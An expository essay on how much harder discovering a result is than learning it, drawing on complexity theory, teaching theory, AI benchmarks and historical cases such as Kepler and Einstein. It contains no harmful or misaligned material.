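# How much harder it is to discover a result than to learn it, and what this means for judging and forecasting AI research

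## What the gap is and how to measure it

Discovering a result is usually harder than learning it from someone who already knows it. A law or theorem that took years to find may take a student an afternoon to follow in a good textbook. The gap is how much more time, or how many more attempts or failures, discovery takes than learning. It matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because people mostly test AI systems on questions with known answers, but would like to infer from the scores how well they can do research, where nobody has the answer yet.

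Factoring a number shows the gap on a small scale. The mathematician Carl Pomerance, in *A Tale of Two Sieves* (1996), recalls a high-school contest that allowed five minutes to split 8051 into its prime factors. The plain method, trial division, tries the primes 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on in order. The first 22 fail, and the 23rd, 83, goes in exactly 97 times. Checking the answer takes a single multiplication, 83 × 97. Someone given the hint "90 squared minus 7 squared" has almost no work to do, because a difference of two squares always splits into a difference times a sum, here (90 − 7) × (90 + 7).

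Pomerance missed the problem. He could have finished the trial divisions in time, but he guessed that a contest problem must have a trick, spent a couple of minutes looking for it, and started dividing too late.

The hint helps so much because it fits this particular number. For 2041, another of Pomerance's examples, trial division is faster. It finds the factor 13 at the sixth prime, while a search for a difference of squares that starts at 46 squared reaches 85 squared minus 72 squared only at the 40th candidate. So part of what the discoverer lacks is knowledge of which method suits the case.

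### Discovery, rediscovery, learning and verification

Discovery means finding a result that, as far as anyone knows, nobody has found before. Rediscovery means finding a result that others already know, without getting it from them. Learning means getting a result from an account by someone who knows it, and verification means checking that a proposed result is correct. A hint is any information about the answer or how to reach it. Even knowing that an answer exists is a hint, and the contestants had it because schoolchildren who are asked to factor a number can assume it isn't prime.

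The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery* notes that "discovery" in its narrowest sense refers only to the "eureka moment", and in its broadest to any successful scientific work. The gap concerns the broad sense, since the eureka moment alone takes little effort.

Machines have both rediscovered known results and discovered new ones. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026), a survey of automated science, describes BACON, an early program that rediscovered the forms of well-known scientific laws from numerical data. Adam, a robot that King and colleagues built to study yeast genes, chose and ran its own experiments and was, by King's account, the first machine to find new scientific knowledge in this way. Controlled studies of the gap rely heavily on rediscovery because experimenters need to know the answer beforehand to mark the work.

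### Finding a result and presenting it

Philosophers of science make a similar distinction. In *Experience and Prediction*, Hans Reichenbach (1938) separated the context of discovery, how a thinker arrives at an idea, from the context of justification, how the thinker presents and justifies it to others. One of his examples was a mathematician, who finds a theorem in one way and presents it to the public in another. Reichenbach called the orderly version a rational reconstruction, which replaces the "vague and fluctuating" links in the original thinking with logical ones.

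Later readers disagree about what Reichenbach was separating. The most common interpretation, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that he separated conceiving a theory from validating it. Aufrecht (2018), in *On the Fall of Reichenbach's Contexts*, argues that he meant a narrower distinction, between the psychologist's job of describing how scientists think and the philosopher's job of describing the arguments they offer. On Aufrecht's reading, a rational reconstruction may even contain logical errors.

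None of these readings implies anything about effort. A reconstruction can be longer than the thought it replaces, because it has to restore steps that the thinker skipped. The difference in effort between discovering a result and learning it comes from what the presentation omits. In his Nobel lecture, *The Development of the Space-Time View of Quantum Electrodynamics* (1965), the physicist Richard Feynman remarked that scientists habitually write papers to "cover all the tracks", without mentioning the blind alleys or the wrong idea that came first. Polished exposition of this kind gives the result and the shortest route to it, so it is excellent for learning but poor evidence of how much work the discovery took. It can also make readers think the result was easier to find than it was, a tendency that psychologists call hindsight bias.

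### Language models, training data and benchmarks

Most of these AI systems are language models. A language model is a program that calculates which pieces of text are likely to follow a given text. It produces an answer, a proof or computer code by repeatedly choosing a piece and adding it to the text. Developers first adjust the model's internal numbers, often many billions of them, until it predicts well across an enormous collection of books, websites, papers and code, which is the core of its training data. They then train it further by rewarding correct or useful answers. Because the model usually chooses each piece partly at random, it may fail a problem on one run and solve it on the next.

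A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the responses. In a known-answer benchmark, somebody recorded the right answers before the test.

The definitions above are harder to apply to a model than to a person. A person who rederives a theorem usually knows whether they once read the proof, but when a model has been trained on a large share of the world's published text, an apparent rediscovery may be partly recall. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) therefore treats discoveries as absent from the training data by definition. But not every result absent from the data is a discovery. A model that finds a result already recorded in a laboratory's unpublished notes has rediscovered it.

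### Six parts of research

Searching for an answer is only part of discovery. In 1840 the philosopher William Whewell counted three elements, as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy: a "happy thought", the labour of developing it until it binds the known facts together, and verification. Dividing the work into six parts is more useful for comparing tests, since a test may supply some parts and leave the rest to the person or model.

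| Part | What the researcher has to do | What polished exposition leaves to the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | Pick a question that is worth answering and within reach | Nothing; the account exists because the choice paid off |
| Framing it | Settle the terms, the assumptions and what would count as an answer | Learning the terms |
| Searching for an answer | Think of possible routes and try them | Following one route that works |
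| Knowing when to stop or change course | Judge whether a failing approach deserves more time | Nothing; the failures do not appear |
| Verification | Check the result, often several times and in several ways | A shorter check, or trust |
| Writing it up | Put the result in an order that others can follow | Reading |

So the reader skips nearly all of the work in the first four parts, and in the last. How much readers verify for themselves varies by field. A reader can check a proof line by line, or multiply 83 by 97, but few readers of a cell biology paper will repeat the experiment.

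People and models under test do less of the work than the researcher but more than the reader. Contestants in Pomerance's contest received a problem that was already chosen and framed, but they still had to search for a solution, change course and check the result. Much of scientific AI has had similar help. As King points out, a predictive model generally receives a human-defined problem, a fixed format for inputs and outputs, human-selected data and an external measure of success.

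Some recent tests isolate a single part of the gap. *EnigmaForge* (2026) tested framing by comparing how models did on tasks when they were given an explicit question and when they had to work out the question from a story. Most of the leading models lost 9 to 20 percentage points without the question, but the effect varied widely between models. DeepSeek 4.1 Flash lost 37 points, Grok-4.6 lost nothing, and one model did better without the question.

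The search for a result can itself be divided into finding a strategy and carrying it out. In *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?*, Hasan, Jain and Samin (2026) took 57 hard olympiad problems and gave each model a sketch of a correct strategy, at most 25 words long. With the sketch, GPT-5.5 produced an acceptable proof in 162 of 171 runs within the first block of computing effort, and in 168 within eight blocks. Carrying out a known strategy was therefore seldom the obstacle for GPT-5.5, and a hint far shorter than a textbook chapter can replace most of the search. Claude Opus 4.8 kept gaining from longer work even with the sketch, so execution was also difficult for that model.

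### Ratios of time and differences in success

The most natural measure of the gap is the time it took to discover a result divided by the time it takes to learn it. This ratio is easy to understand, and for historical cases there is often nothing better. But both numbers are rough. The discovery time usually comes from the story of the person who succeeded, so it leaves out everyone who worked on the same problem and failed. It may also include years when the discoverer was mostly doing other things. The learning time depends on the quality of the explanation and on how much the reader already knows.

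The ratio also does not always exceed one. *When is it faster to rediscover something on your own*, an essay on LessWrong, describes cutting the bindings off books with a heavy manual blade, and reports that telling a new helper nothing would have been much faster than explaining the method. Some skills are hard to put into words, so explaining them saves little time.

Experiments more often measure the difference in people's or models' success rates with and without the answer or a hint. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) did this with puzzles that people had posted online, 40 of which came with hints. Without the hints, GPT-6.1 Sol's accuracy on those 40 fell by 10.5 percentage points and Claude Opus 5.5's fell by 15. Nearly all of the loss came from puzzles with two or more hints (23.5 and 26.3 points); on puzzles with only one, scores changed by at most 4.8 points. The other 215 puzzles were identical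 in both runs and serve as a control; accuracy on them changed by at most 1.4 points. The hints did help, but 40 puzzles are too few to estimate the size of the effect precisely.

A comparison like this holds the problem and the solver constant, which no historical ratio can do. Its weakness is that a difference in percentage points doesn't measure how much more effort the problem takes without the hint. A fall from 95% to 80% and a fall from 20% to 5% are both 15 points, but with repeated attempts the first raises the average number of tries by about a fifth and the second quadruples it. If nobody succeeds without the hint in the hour allowed, we cannot tell from the experiment whether the problem needs two hours or a century.

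### The expected cost of repeated attempts

The remaining measure combines success rate and cost. Suppose each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, independently of earlier attempts. Let N be the average number of attempts up to and including the first success. The searcher always makes one attempt and, with probability 1 − p, fails and has to start again, so N = 1 + (1 − p)N, which gives N = 1/p. The expected cost of a success is therefore c/p, which is infinite when p is zero. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) uses this quantity to compare language models by the expected amount of money spent per correct answer.

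If each attempt at a result takes 2 days and has a 1 in 200 chance of success, the expected time to discover it is 2 ÷ (1/200), or 400 days. If a good account of the result takes one day to read, the gap is 400 to 1. Search times vary widely around that average. Half of all searchers would succeed within 278 days, while about one in twenty would still have nothing after 1,200. A polished account describes only the two-day attempt that worked.

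The formula makes assumptions that often fail in research. One is that p is the same for every problem. In *The Retry Tax*, Huang (2026) gives an example in which half the tasks have a 0.9 chance of success per attempt and half have 0.1. The average chance is 0.5, which suggests two attempts per success. But most of the easy tasks are solved on the first attempt. After one failure, 90% of the remaining tasks are hard ones, and the chance that the next attempt succeeds is only 0.18. Finishing every task would take an average of about 5.6 attempts per task. Huang found the same pattern in recorded runs of an AI coding system on 500 software tasks. First attempts cost about $0.70 per success. Each additional success cost about $3 on the second attempt, $7 on the third and $10 on the fourth. The open problems of an old field have probably gone through a similar selection, since earlier attempts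 failed to solve them. If so, a success rate based on solved problems will be too high for them.

Assuming that a failed attempt contributes nothing to later ones causes an error in the opposite direction. Trial division never tries the same prime twice, so on 8051 it must finish within 24 divisions. Hasan and colleagues point out that an unfinished proof attempt may already contain the right strategy and need only more time. When they forecast Claude Opus 4.8's results by treating each further block of work as independent of the work before it, the typical error was 7.2 solved runs out of 171. Allowing for progress already made reduced the error to 2.9.

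On a benchmark, one can estimate p by running a model many times and counting the successes. For a scientific field, the count has to come from records, which over-represent successes. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) calculates that if published papers present about 92% of their hypotheses as successful, the literature overstates the true share by some 56 percentage points, which would leave about 36% that hold up. Even the 36% covers only published hypotheses. The count should also include attempts that researchers abandoned without writing them up, but hardly anyone has a record of those.

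## Why finding can cost more than checking or being taught

Computer scientists can ask precisely whether finding an answer is harder than checking it. A problem is in NP if a computer can check a proposed answer in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube. Factoring is in NP because a computer can check proposed factors with one multiplication.

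The standard example is 3-SAT. The input is a list of clauses with three entries each, such as "A or B or not C", built from n variables that can each be true or false. The task is to choose values that make every clause true. Anyone can check a choice in one pass through the list. But the obvious way to find values that work is to try all 2^n combinations, and each extra variable doubles the work. With 100 variables there are about 1.3 × 10^30 combinations, and a computer that tested a billion per second would need about 40 trillion years to test them all.

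P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and the P versus NP question is whether every NP problem belongs to it. The answer depends on 3-SAT alone, because a polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT would yield one for every other NP problem. One of those problems is finding a formal proof of limited length, since a computer can check such a proof line by line. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that if P equals NP, a computer could efficiently find the proof of any theorem whose formal proof is not too long. If P and NP differ, every algorithm for 3-SAT would be slow on some formulas, and finding would be harder than checking in the worst case.

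Nobody has proved that P and NP differ. *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, includes Bill Gasarch's notes from about two years earlier on why he thought they do. One reason was that many people had looked for fast algorithms and failed. He gave more weight to a second reason, that a fast algorithm for satisfiability would make every NP problem easy. The notes also covered two narrower conjectures, about the fastest way to find three numbers that sum to zero and the fastest way to find all the shortest routes in a network. For these he could point to failed attempts, but he had no reason comparable to the second. In October 2026 an Anthropic model found faster algorithms for both problems, as Scott Aaronson mentions in *Podcast about the Topic* (2026), so both conjectures were false.

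### What the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis changed

Even if P ≠ NP, 3-SAT might take only slightly more than polynomial time. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed a much stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). Under ETH, there is a constant c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, so each extra variable multiplies the work by at least some fixed factor greater than 1 on average. The best algorithms then known had reduced that factor from 2 to about 1.3, but their running time still grew exponentially.

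In October 2026, OpenAI, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, and Anthropic, in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), announced separate algorithms, both found by AI models, that refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), gives the new running time as 2^(C · n · log log n / √(log n)) for some constant C, ignoring a polynomial factor. This exponent grows more slowly than n, so for every fixed c > 0 the running time falls below 2^(cn) once n is large enough, which ETH says is impossible.

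The improvement sets in extremely slowly as n grows. If we ignore the constant and take logarithms to base 2, the exponent is still 66% of n when n is 2^100, and 13% when n is 2^10,000. No computer could store a formula anywhere near that large. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that the main version of OpenAI's algorithm tries every combination on any input with fewer than 2^(10^10) variables. A second version does the same below 2^131,071 variables and clauses. In *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, Majdoddin (2026) estimated that, on formulas with as many clauses as variables, Anthropic's original algorithm overtakes the best earlier methods at about 2^33,858 clauses. An improved version does so at about 2^420, which is still far more than the roughly 2^266 atoms in the observable universe.

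So finding takes less computation than theorists had assumed, though only in principle, and it still takes far more than checking. P versus NP remains open. Fortnow says the 3-SAT algorithm offers no improvement on other NP problems, such as the travelling salesman problem, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

Theorists had also used ETH to argue that hundreds of other problems are hard. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that many of those arguments still hold under a weaker hypothesis from 1990, which the new algorithms do not contradict. The weaker hypothesis says that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps for any fixed ε > 0. For a million variables and ε = 0.01, that exponent is about 871,000 rather than a million. For example, finding a tour that visits every point of a flat network once needs an exponent proportional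 to √n under ETH, and more than n^(1/2−ε) under the weaker hypothesis.

The weaker hypothesis is also unproved, and what happened to ETH is a reason to be cautious about it. For 27 years researchers found algorithms that lowered the fixed factor but none that removed it, and many theorists took this as a sign that no such algorithm existed. This long record of failure shows that the search was hard for them, but it is much weaker evidence of how hard the search has to be.

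### Learning from a teacher

Checking a result also differs from learning it. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls spending many hours as a graduate student on a handwritten proof, until he felt he had checked every step. But he "had nothing" when his adviser asked for the intuition behind it.

Computers can now check proofs, which makes the difference easier to see. In early October 2026 OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems. The proof came with a version that a computer could check, but it was so badly written that, according to Aaronson, specialists struggled to follow it. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture since about 2009, spent nearly all her time for several weeks working to understand the proof with colleagues and an AI model.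 She then planned to explain its main ideas to other theorists in a two-hour talk, half of it background. Her audience would not learn every detail, but they would avoid most of the work she had done to understand the proof.

Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, made the value of a teacher precise. Their learner starts with a list of possible rules, each of which sorts objects into positive and negative. The teacher knows which rule is right and shows the learner labelled examples. A teaching sequence for a rule is a set of examples that fits that rule and no other on the list. The teaching dimension is the number of examples that the hardest rule needs when the teacher chooses as well as possible:

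teaching dimension = the maximum, over all rules on the list, of the length of the rule's shortest teaching sequence.

The examples have to work for any learner who discards the rules they contradict, so the teacher and learner cannot agree on a code, such as using the 17th object to mean the 17th rule.

Suppose 1,000 points lie in a row, and all points from some threshold onwards are positive and all earlier ones are negative. The threshold can be in 1,001 places, counting the cases where all points are positive or all are negative. A teacher can show where it is with at most two examples, the last negative point and the first positive one.

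A learner without a teacher can ask about the middle point, discard the half that the answer rules out, and repeat. Ten questions are enough to narrow 2^10 = 1,024 possibilities to one.

A learner who has to take examples at random does much worse. Suppose the learner sets the threshold at the lowest positive example seen so far. The error is 1% or more only if none of the examples is among the ten points from the true threshold upwards. One random example misses those points with probability 0.99, so n examples all miss them with probability 0.99^n, which first falls below 5% at n = 299. The answer is still only approximate at that stage. Finding the exact threshold requires seeing the points immediately on either side of it, which takes 1,500 random draws on average.

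Most of the saving therefore comes from being able to choose the questions. A scientist who can run the most informative experiment gains much less from a teacher than one who must wait for data. The advantage of choosing also grows with the precision required. In *A Computational Teaching Theory for Bayesian Learners* (Zhu, 2012), the error on a continuous line after n examples shrinks roughly as 1/n when the examples are random and as 1/2^n when the learner chooses them by bisection.

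Some rules are hard to teach by example. Goldman and Kearns describe a list in which either every object is positive or exactly one is negative. If there is an exception, the teacher only has to show that object. But to teach that none of 1,000 objects is an exception, the teacher must show all 1,000, since any object left out might be the exception. A human teacher would say "they are all positive", but the ban on codes rules this out. Teaching dimension is therefore a better model of learning from worked examples than of learning from a textbook, which can state the rule.

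It can also be hard to find a good lesson. Each example eliminates some of the wrong rules, and the teacher wants the smallest set of examples that eliminates them all. *On the Limits of Efficient Teachability* (Servedio, 2001) gives a natural list of rules for which finding that set is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as 3-SAT. Good explanations of proofs can be hard to find too. Fortnow says he did not really understand the proof he had checked as a student until years later, when he and Sophie Laplante wrote a new version based on another mathematician's simpler argument. Learning time can keep falling long after a discovery because people go on looking for better explanations, and that work is part of neither the discoverer's effort nor the reader's.

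### What a hint is worth

Goldman and Kearns's learner has a list of possible rules, but in 1973 Leonid Levin described a search that works without one. The answer can be the output of any computer program, as long as there is a way to check it.

Levin's search runs all possible programs side by side. A program that is l bits long gets a share of 1/2^l of the computing time, so short programs get the most. (The programs use a format in which no program is the beginning of another, which keeps the shares from adding up to more than one.) Whenever a program produces an output, the search checks whether it solves the problem. Suppose that some program of length l would produce the answer, and the check would confirm it, in t steps altogether. That program will have had its t steps once the whole search has run for

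t ÷ (1/2^l) = 2^l × t steps.

Anyone who already has the program needs only t steps, so the factor 2^l comes from not knowing which program to run. If the program is 20 bits long and takes 1,000 steps, the search takes about a billion steps. A hint that leaves only 10 bits to find reduces this to about a million. In general, a hint that leaves k fewer bits to find makes the search up to 2^k times faster. The speedup can be smaller because the search without the hint may finish sooner by finding a longer program that runs faster.

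An algorithm's length l stays the same however large the input is, so on 3-SAT formulas that have a solution, Levin's search is slower than the best possible algorithm by at most a constant factor, apart from the time spent checking. If P equals NP, we have therefore had a polynomial-time method for finding these solutions since 1973. It would be useless in practice, because even a program of 1,000 bits, about 125 characters of text, makes the constant 2^1,000, or roughly 10^301.

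Research cannot work like this, or nobody would have discovered anything complicated. Researchers know concepts and methods that make promising ideas short to express, and they usually learn something from a failed attempt, whereas Levin's search doesn't use information from failed attempts. The formula is best read as the computation needed to search with no relevant knowledge.

A hint's value in bits also differs from its length. In an experiment in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, a language model had 16 attempts to name the chemical formula of each of 1,000 materials from a description. With the ordinary description, it succeeded on 27.8% of them. The researchers then added parts of the reasoning of a stronger model that had seen the answer. The first quarter did not help, the first half raised success to 56.4%, and the whole text raised it to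 97.3%. Across its 16 attempts, the model gave nearly 14 different formulas on average when it had only the list of chemical elements, and 1.4 when it had the full reasoning. The hints worked by narrowing the candidates, as in Levin's search, although the full text probably left the model with little to do but read off the answer.

### Logical depth

Levin's formula has two parts, the work of finding the program and the time t that the program takes to run. In 1988 Charles Bennett proposed a measure of the second, which he called logical depth. The depth of a string of symbols is the running time of the fastest program that produces it, counting only programs at most s bits longer than the shortest one. Bennett allowed the extra s bits so that a string would not count as deep merely because its shortest program is slow.

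A million zeros are shallow because a short program prints them quickly. A million random coin tosses are also shallow, because their shortest program has to contain the tosses themselves and only needs to print them. A table of the Moon's positions for the next century is deeper. A short program can calculate it from the laws of motion and a few measurements, but the calculation takes time, and anyone who receives the table doesn't have to repeat it. Bennett suggested that the value of a message lies in this saved work.

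The definition is less useful for very short results. The answer to a yes-or-no question is never deep, even if it took a century to settle, because a tiny program can print "yes". The work of settling the question shows up only in something longer, such as the proof. Depth also leaves out the work of finding the program. If a law of nature gives its predictions almost instantly, those predictions are shallow, even if the law took decades to discover. No one can calculate depth exactly in general, because no method reliably finds the shortest program for a string.

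### Discovery and facts seen only once

*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, which appeared in November 2026, is mainly about how often a language model will produce true statements that were not in its training data. It starts from an old statistical estimate named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing. If a birdwatcher records 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species seen only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20 in 100. Seeing many species only once suggests that many others remain unseen.

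The paper applies this to facts. A monofact is a statement that occurs exactly once in the training data, and the monofact rate μ is the number of monofacts divided by the number of documents, N. The theory divides unseen statements into a small "frontier" of plausible candidates and a vast remainder that is almost entirely false. Given the training data, each candidate on the frontier has a probability between α and β of being true. The theorem then states that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training data, the expected share of a model's output that consists of discoveries is at most

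β × (μ + calibration error + √(3 ln(3/δ) ÷ N)).

Calibration error measures how far the model's probabilities are from the real frequencies. The last term accounts for random variation in the sample and shrinks as N grows.

A second theorem gives a minimum. Leaving out terms that are small when there are many documents and false statements greatly outnumber true ones, it is

α × (1 − ρ) × (μ − calibration error),

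where ρ is the share of the model's unseen statements that fall outside the frontier. Take μ = 20%, α = 10%, β = 50% and ρ = 50%. With perfect calibration, discoveries make up between 1% and 10% of the output. With a calibration error of 5 percentage points, the range widens to between 0.75% and 12.5%. The model also has to produce falsehoods. If every candidate on the frontier is as likely to be true as false, it can expect one false statement from the frontier for every discovery.

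Several of the assumptions are doubtful for real science. The theory assumes that each document contains exactly one statement and that every statement is true, which is plainly not the case in the scientific literature. It also assumes a fixed set of possible statements, which excludes discoveries that need a new concept to express them. The most important is the frontier assumption, that the training data make some unseen truths look plausible. The paper shows that discovery is practically impossible if all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, as in the earlier theory it builds on, but the theorem doesn't explain how the data make some truths look more plausible. According to the paper, α and β are also difficult to estimate, so nobody can yet use the formulas to predict a discovery rate.

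The researchers tested the predicted trend by training two models on sets of materials with monofact rates from 0% to 100%. They then asked the models for materials that had entered a public database later, which was rediscovery because other people had already recorded them. One model, gpt-oss-20b, succeeded within 16 attempts 21.3% of the time at the lowest monofact rate and 27.8% at the highest. The rise persisted in a separate test that kept the variety of the training set constant. When the researchers trained on the same data three or five times, calibration got worse and the trend disappeared, as the theory predicts.

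These results support the direction of the effect more than the size of the bounds. Most of the success occurred even at a monofact rate of zero, perhaps because the models had learned much of their chemistry from earlier training data that the researchers did not control. The experiment also counted combinations of elements that occurred once, while the theorem counts individual statements. Finally, the theorem concerns single outputs, so even a low success rate per output may be no obstacle where attempts take little effort and a reliable check is available.

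### Typical cases and the choice of problem

P versus NP concerns the worst case. A few difficult formulas of every size are enough to make 3-SAT hard, even if nearly all the formulas people care about are easy. Engineers routinely solve very large formulas with CDCL solvers, programs that record the reason for each dead end to avoid hitting it again. Fortnow predicts that the algorithm that refuted ETH will never beat them. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* he also suggests that, apart from breaking codes, few practical tasks remain that would need P to equal NP. He admits, too, that in 2022 he did not foresee that AI would be finding proofs within five years. All of this is consistent with the theory, because a proof that P and NP differ would not show how often scientists' questions are among the hard ones.

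The formal models also start after somebody has chosen the problem. A 3-SAT solver is given a formula, Goldman and Kearns's learner is given a list of rules, and Levin's search is given a test for the right answer. The theory of monofacts starts with a fixed set of statements and counts every new truth equally, whether or not anyone would want to know it. Researchers often spend years deciding what to ask and what would count as an answer, and we can learn how much work this takes only from the history of discoveries.

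## What the history of science shows about the cost of discovery

Some scientists left enough letters and notebooks for historians to follow a discovery almost month by month, including the time spent on the wrong question. One example is Johannes Kepler's work on the orbit of Mars. Mars moves around the Sun in an ellipse, a slightly flattened circle with two points inside it called foci. The distances from any point on the ellipse to the two foci add up to the same total, and the Sun is at one focus. A student can learn this in a few minutes, but Kepler took about five years to find it.

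### Kepler and the orbit of Mars

In his twenties, Kepler decided that God had spaced the planets according to the five regular solids, which include the cube and the tetrahedron. Early in 1600 he joined the astronomer Tycho Brahe near Prague, hoping to get better planetary distances to test this theory. Voelkel (2001), in *The Composition of Kepler's Astronomia nova*, recounts that Tycho would not provide them and gave him only observations of Mars. Tycho's choice was lucky because, according to MacTutor's *Kepler's Planetary Laws*, Mars is the only planet whose orbit differs from a circle by enough to detect without a telescope. Kepler also had some 30 years of Tycho's observations to use, so counting only his own five years leaves out a large part of the work behind the discovery.

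Astronomers had built planetary orbits out of circles since antiquity. Kepler started with a circle centred some way from the Sun, and a second off-centre point, the equant, from which the planet would appear to move at a constant rate. He fitted this model to the observations by repeated trial calculations, and asked readers who found the procedure tedious to pity him, since he had gone through it at least seventy times.

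The resulting model gave Mars's direction from the Sun to within 2 minutes of arc (a minute is a sixtieth of a degree) but put the planet at the wrong distance (*Johannes Kepler*, Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography, 2008). When Kepler moved the circle to correct the distance, the error in direction rose to as much as 8 minutes, about a quarter of the Moon's width. He could not blame the observations, because Tycho's errors were usually 2 minutes or less (Gingerich, *The great Martian catastrophe and how Kepler fixed it*, 2011).

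Kepler next tried an egg-shaped orbit, and he called the calculations a labyrinth. In July 1603 he told a fellow astronomer, David Fabricius, that the work of the ancient geometers would have given him all he needed if the curve were a perfect ellipse, but he did not yet believe that it was. By early 1605 he had written 51 chapters of his book on Mars and still did not have the right orbit.

New calculations then showed that the orbit ran midway between the egg and the circle. The gap between the orbit and the circle is only 0.00429 of the circle's radius at its widest. In a passage quoted in slides for a Michigan State University class, Kepler describes puzzling over this number until he happened to notice that the secant (one divided by the cosine) of an angle he already knew, 5°18′, is 1.00429. The angle depended on how far the Sun lay from the centre of the orbit, so the match connected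 the orbit's shape with the Sun's position.

Kepler then tried a curve he called "puffy-cheeked", which agreed with Tycho's observations, but he rejected it because of a mistake in his own calculation. By this time he knew an ellipse would fit too, but he could not see how the magnetic force that he thought moved the planets would produce one. He accepted the ellipse only after he found a way to reconcile it with this force.

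The observations alone did not settle the shape of the orbit. According to Gingerich, several other ovals would have fitted them equally well, and Fabricius matched them with a combination of circles. Kepler preferred the ellipse because having the Sun at a focus suggested a physical cause, although his physics was badly wrong. Historians still disagree about the order of his steps. *How did Kepler Discover his First Two Laws?* (Scientific American, 1972) argues that he probably thought of the ellipse before he calculated the distances that supposedly led him to it. According to MacTutor, he constructed a curve geometrically and then proved that it was an ellipse, rather than picking an ellipse and checking it against the data.

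It is also unclear how many years to count. Kepler had the ellipse in 1605, five years after he started, but he worked mainly on optics for about 15 months of that time. A dispute with Tycho's heirs then delayed the book until 1609. The University of Illinois lecture slide *New Astronomy (1609)* gives the time as almost ten years and omits the other ovals that came between the 8-minute error and the ellipse.

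Suppose Kepler did the equivalent of four years of full-time work, or about 8,000 hours. If a student learns the law in a one-hour lecture, the ratio is 8,000 to 1. If learning it means working through the geometry and checking it against Tycho's observations, which might take a 40-hour week, the ratio is 200 to 1. What counts as learning changes the ratio far more than any uncertainty about how long Kepler worked.

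### Einstein's eight years

Albert Einstein began working towards general relativity, his theory of gravity, in 1907. His first idea was that a person in free fall feels no gravity, so gravity and acceleration must be closely connected. John D. Norton, a historian and philosopher of science, has studied the notebook that Einstein kept in Zurich in 1912 and 1913. By then Einstein had realised that he could describe gravity as a curvature of space and time. He still needed the field equations, which relate the curvature to the matter that causes it.

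The early pages contain what Norton calls beginner's questions. Einstein used physical reasoning to work out a mathematical operation that he could have learned from the right textbook. By the usual account, his friend Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician, then went to the library and found a 1901 article describing the Riemann tensor, the measure of curvature Einstein needed.

With its help, Einstein soon wrote down equations very close to the final ones, but he decided they were wrong. *Untying the Knot* (Janssen and Renn, 2004) dates these equations to about three years before he published the theory's field equations in November 1915.

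His reasons had to do with coordinates, the numbers that label places and times. Einstein wanted equations that would keep the same form in any coordinates. They also had to agree with Newton's law when gravity is weak, which physicists check by choosing coordinates that make the comparison simple. Physicists now treat that choice as a convenience and make a different one for the next problem. In Physics Today (2015), the same two historians argue that Einstein made his choice of coordinates a permanent part of the theory. A single choice then had to reproduce Newton's law, conserve energy and momentum, and work for a rotating observer. The one he tried failed for rotation.

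Norton points to another error, Einstein's assumption that in a weak, unchanging field only one of the ten quantities that describe the geometry would vary from place to place. This assumption was enough to make the comparison with Newton's law fail. *Research Notes on Relativity*, from the edition of Einstein's collected papers, similarly attributes his rejection of the equations to his mistaken belief that they did not give Newton's law.

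Einstein and Kepler had both found something that worked and then rejected it because they checked it wrongly. The simple picture of search, in which a researcher tries candidates until one passes a check, assumes that the check is reliable. If the check wrongly rejects half of all correct answers, each attempt is half as likely to succeed and the expected number of attempts doubles. In practice the search can take even longer, because a researcher who has rejected the right answer may stop looking near it.

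In 1913 Einstein and Grossmann published different equations, which kept their form only in some coordinates. That August Einstein found an argument that seemed to rule out any equations valid in all coordinates, and it made him more comfortable with the ones he had. He kept them for more than two years. In September 1915 he found that they failed for rotation, and in October he found a flaw in his proof that they were the only possible ones. On 4 November he submitted a paper with the equations he had set aside in Zurich. He corrected them twice in the next three weeks, reaching the final version on 25 November.

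Einstein's work in the years in between helped him find the new equations. The *Physics Today* article shows that he got them by changing one definition, that of the gravitational field, inside the mathematical framework he had built for the old ones. Renn, in *Standing on the Shoulders of a Dwarf*, calls general relativity a triumph of the erroneous theory. Later in life Einstein said that only a formal mathematical principle could have led to the equations. Janssen and Renn consider this a highly misleading account of what he did, and suggest that he had come to believe it partly because it supported his approach to the new theory he was then working on.

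A physics student who already has the necessary mathematics can learn general relativity in a one-semester course, with perhaps a lecture or two on the field equations. Einstein's eight years are 24 times as long as a four-month semester. This ratio is much smaller than Kepler's because general relativity is also hard to learn, though few people would say it was easier to discover than elliptical orbits.

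Historians studying Einstein's notebook have themselves found it harder to discover a result than to learn it. On one page Einstein shows that an object sliding freely on a curved surface follows the shortest path, an idea very close to the central one of his later theory. The historian Tilman Sauer was the first to work out what Einstein was doing there. Norton remarks that this is easy to see once somebody has explained it and "virtually impossible" before.

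### Krebs and the citric acid cycle

Theorists such as Kepler and Einstein could test an idea by calculation, but the biochemist Hans Krebs had to do an experiment. In 1937 he discovered the citric acid cycle, the circular series of reactions through which cells break down most of their food. Holmes (1998), in *Der historische Ursprung des Krebs-Cyclus*, reconstructed the work from Krebs's laboratory notebooks, which survive in full for the relevant years.

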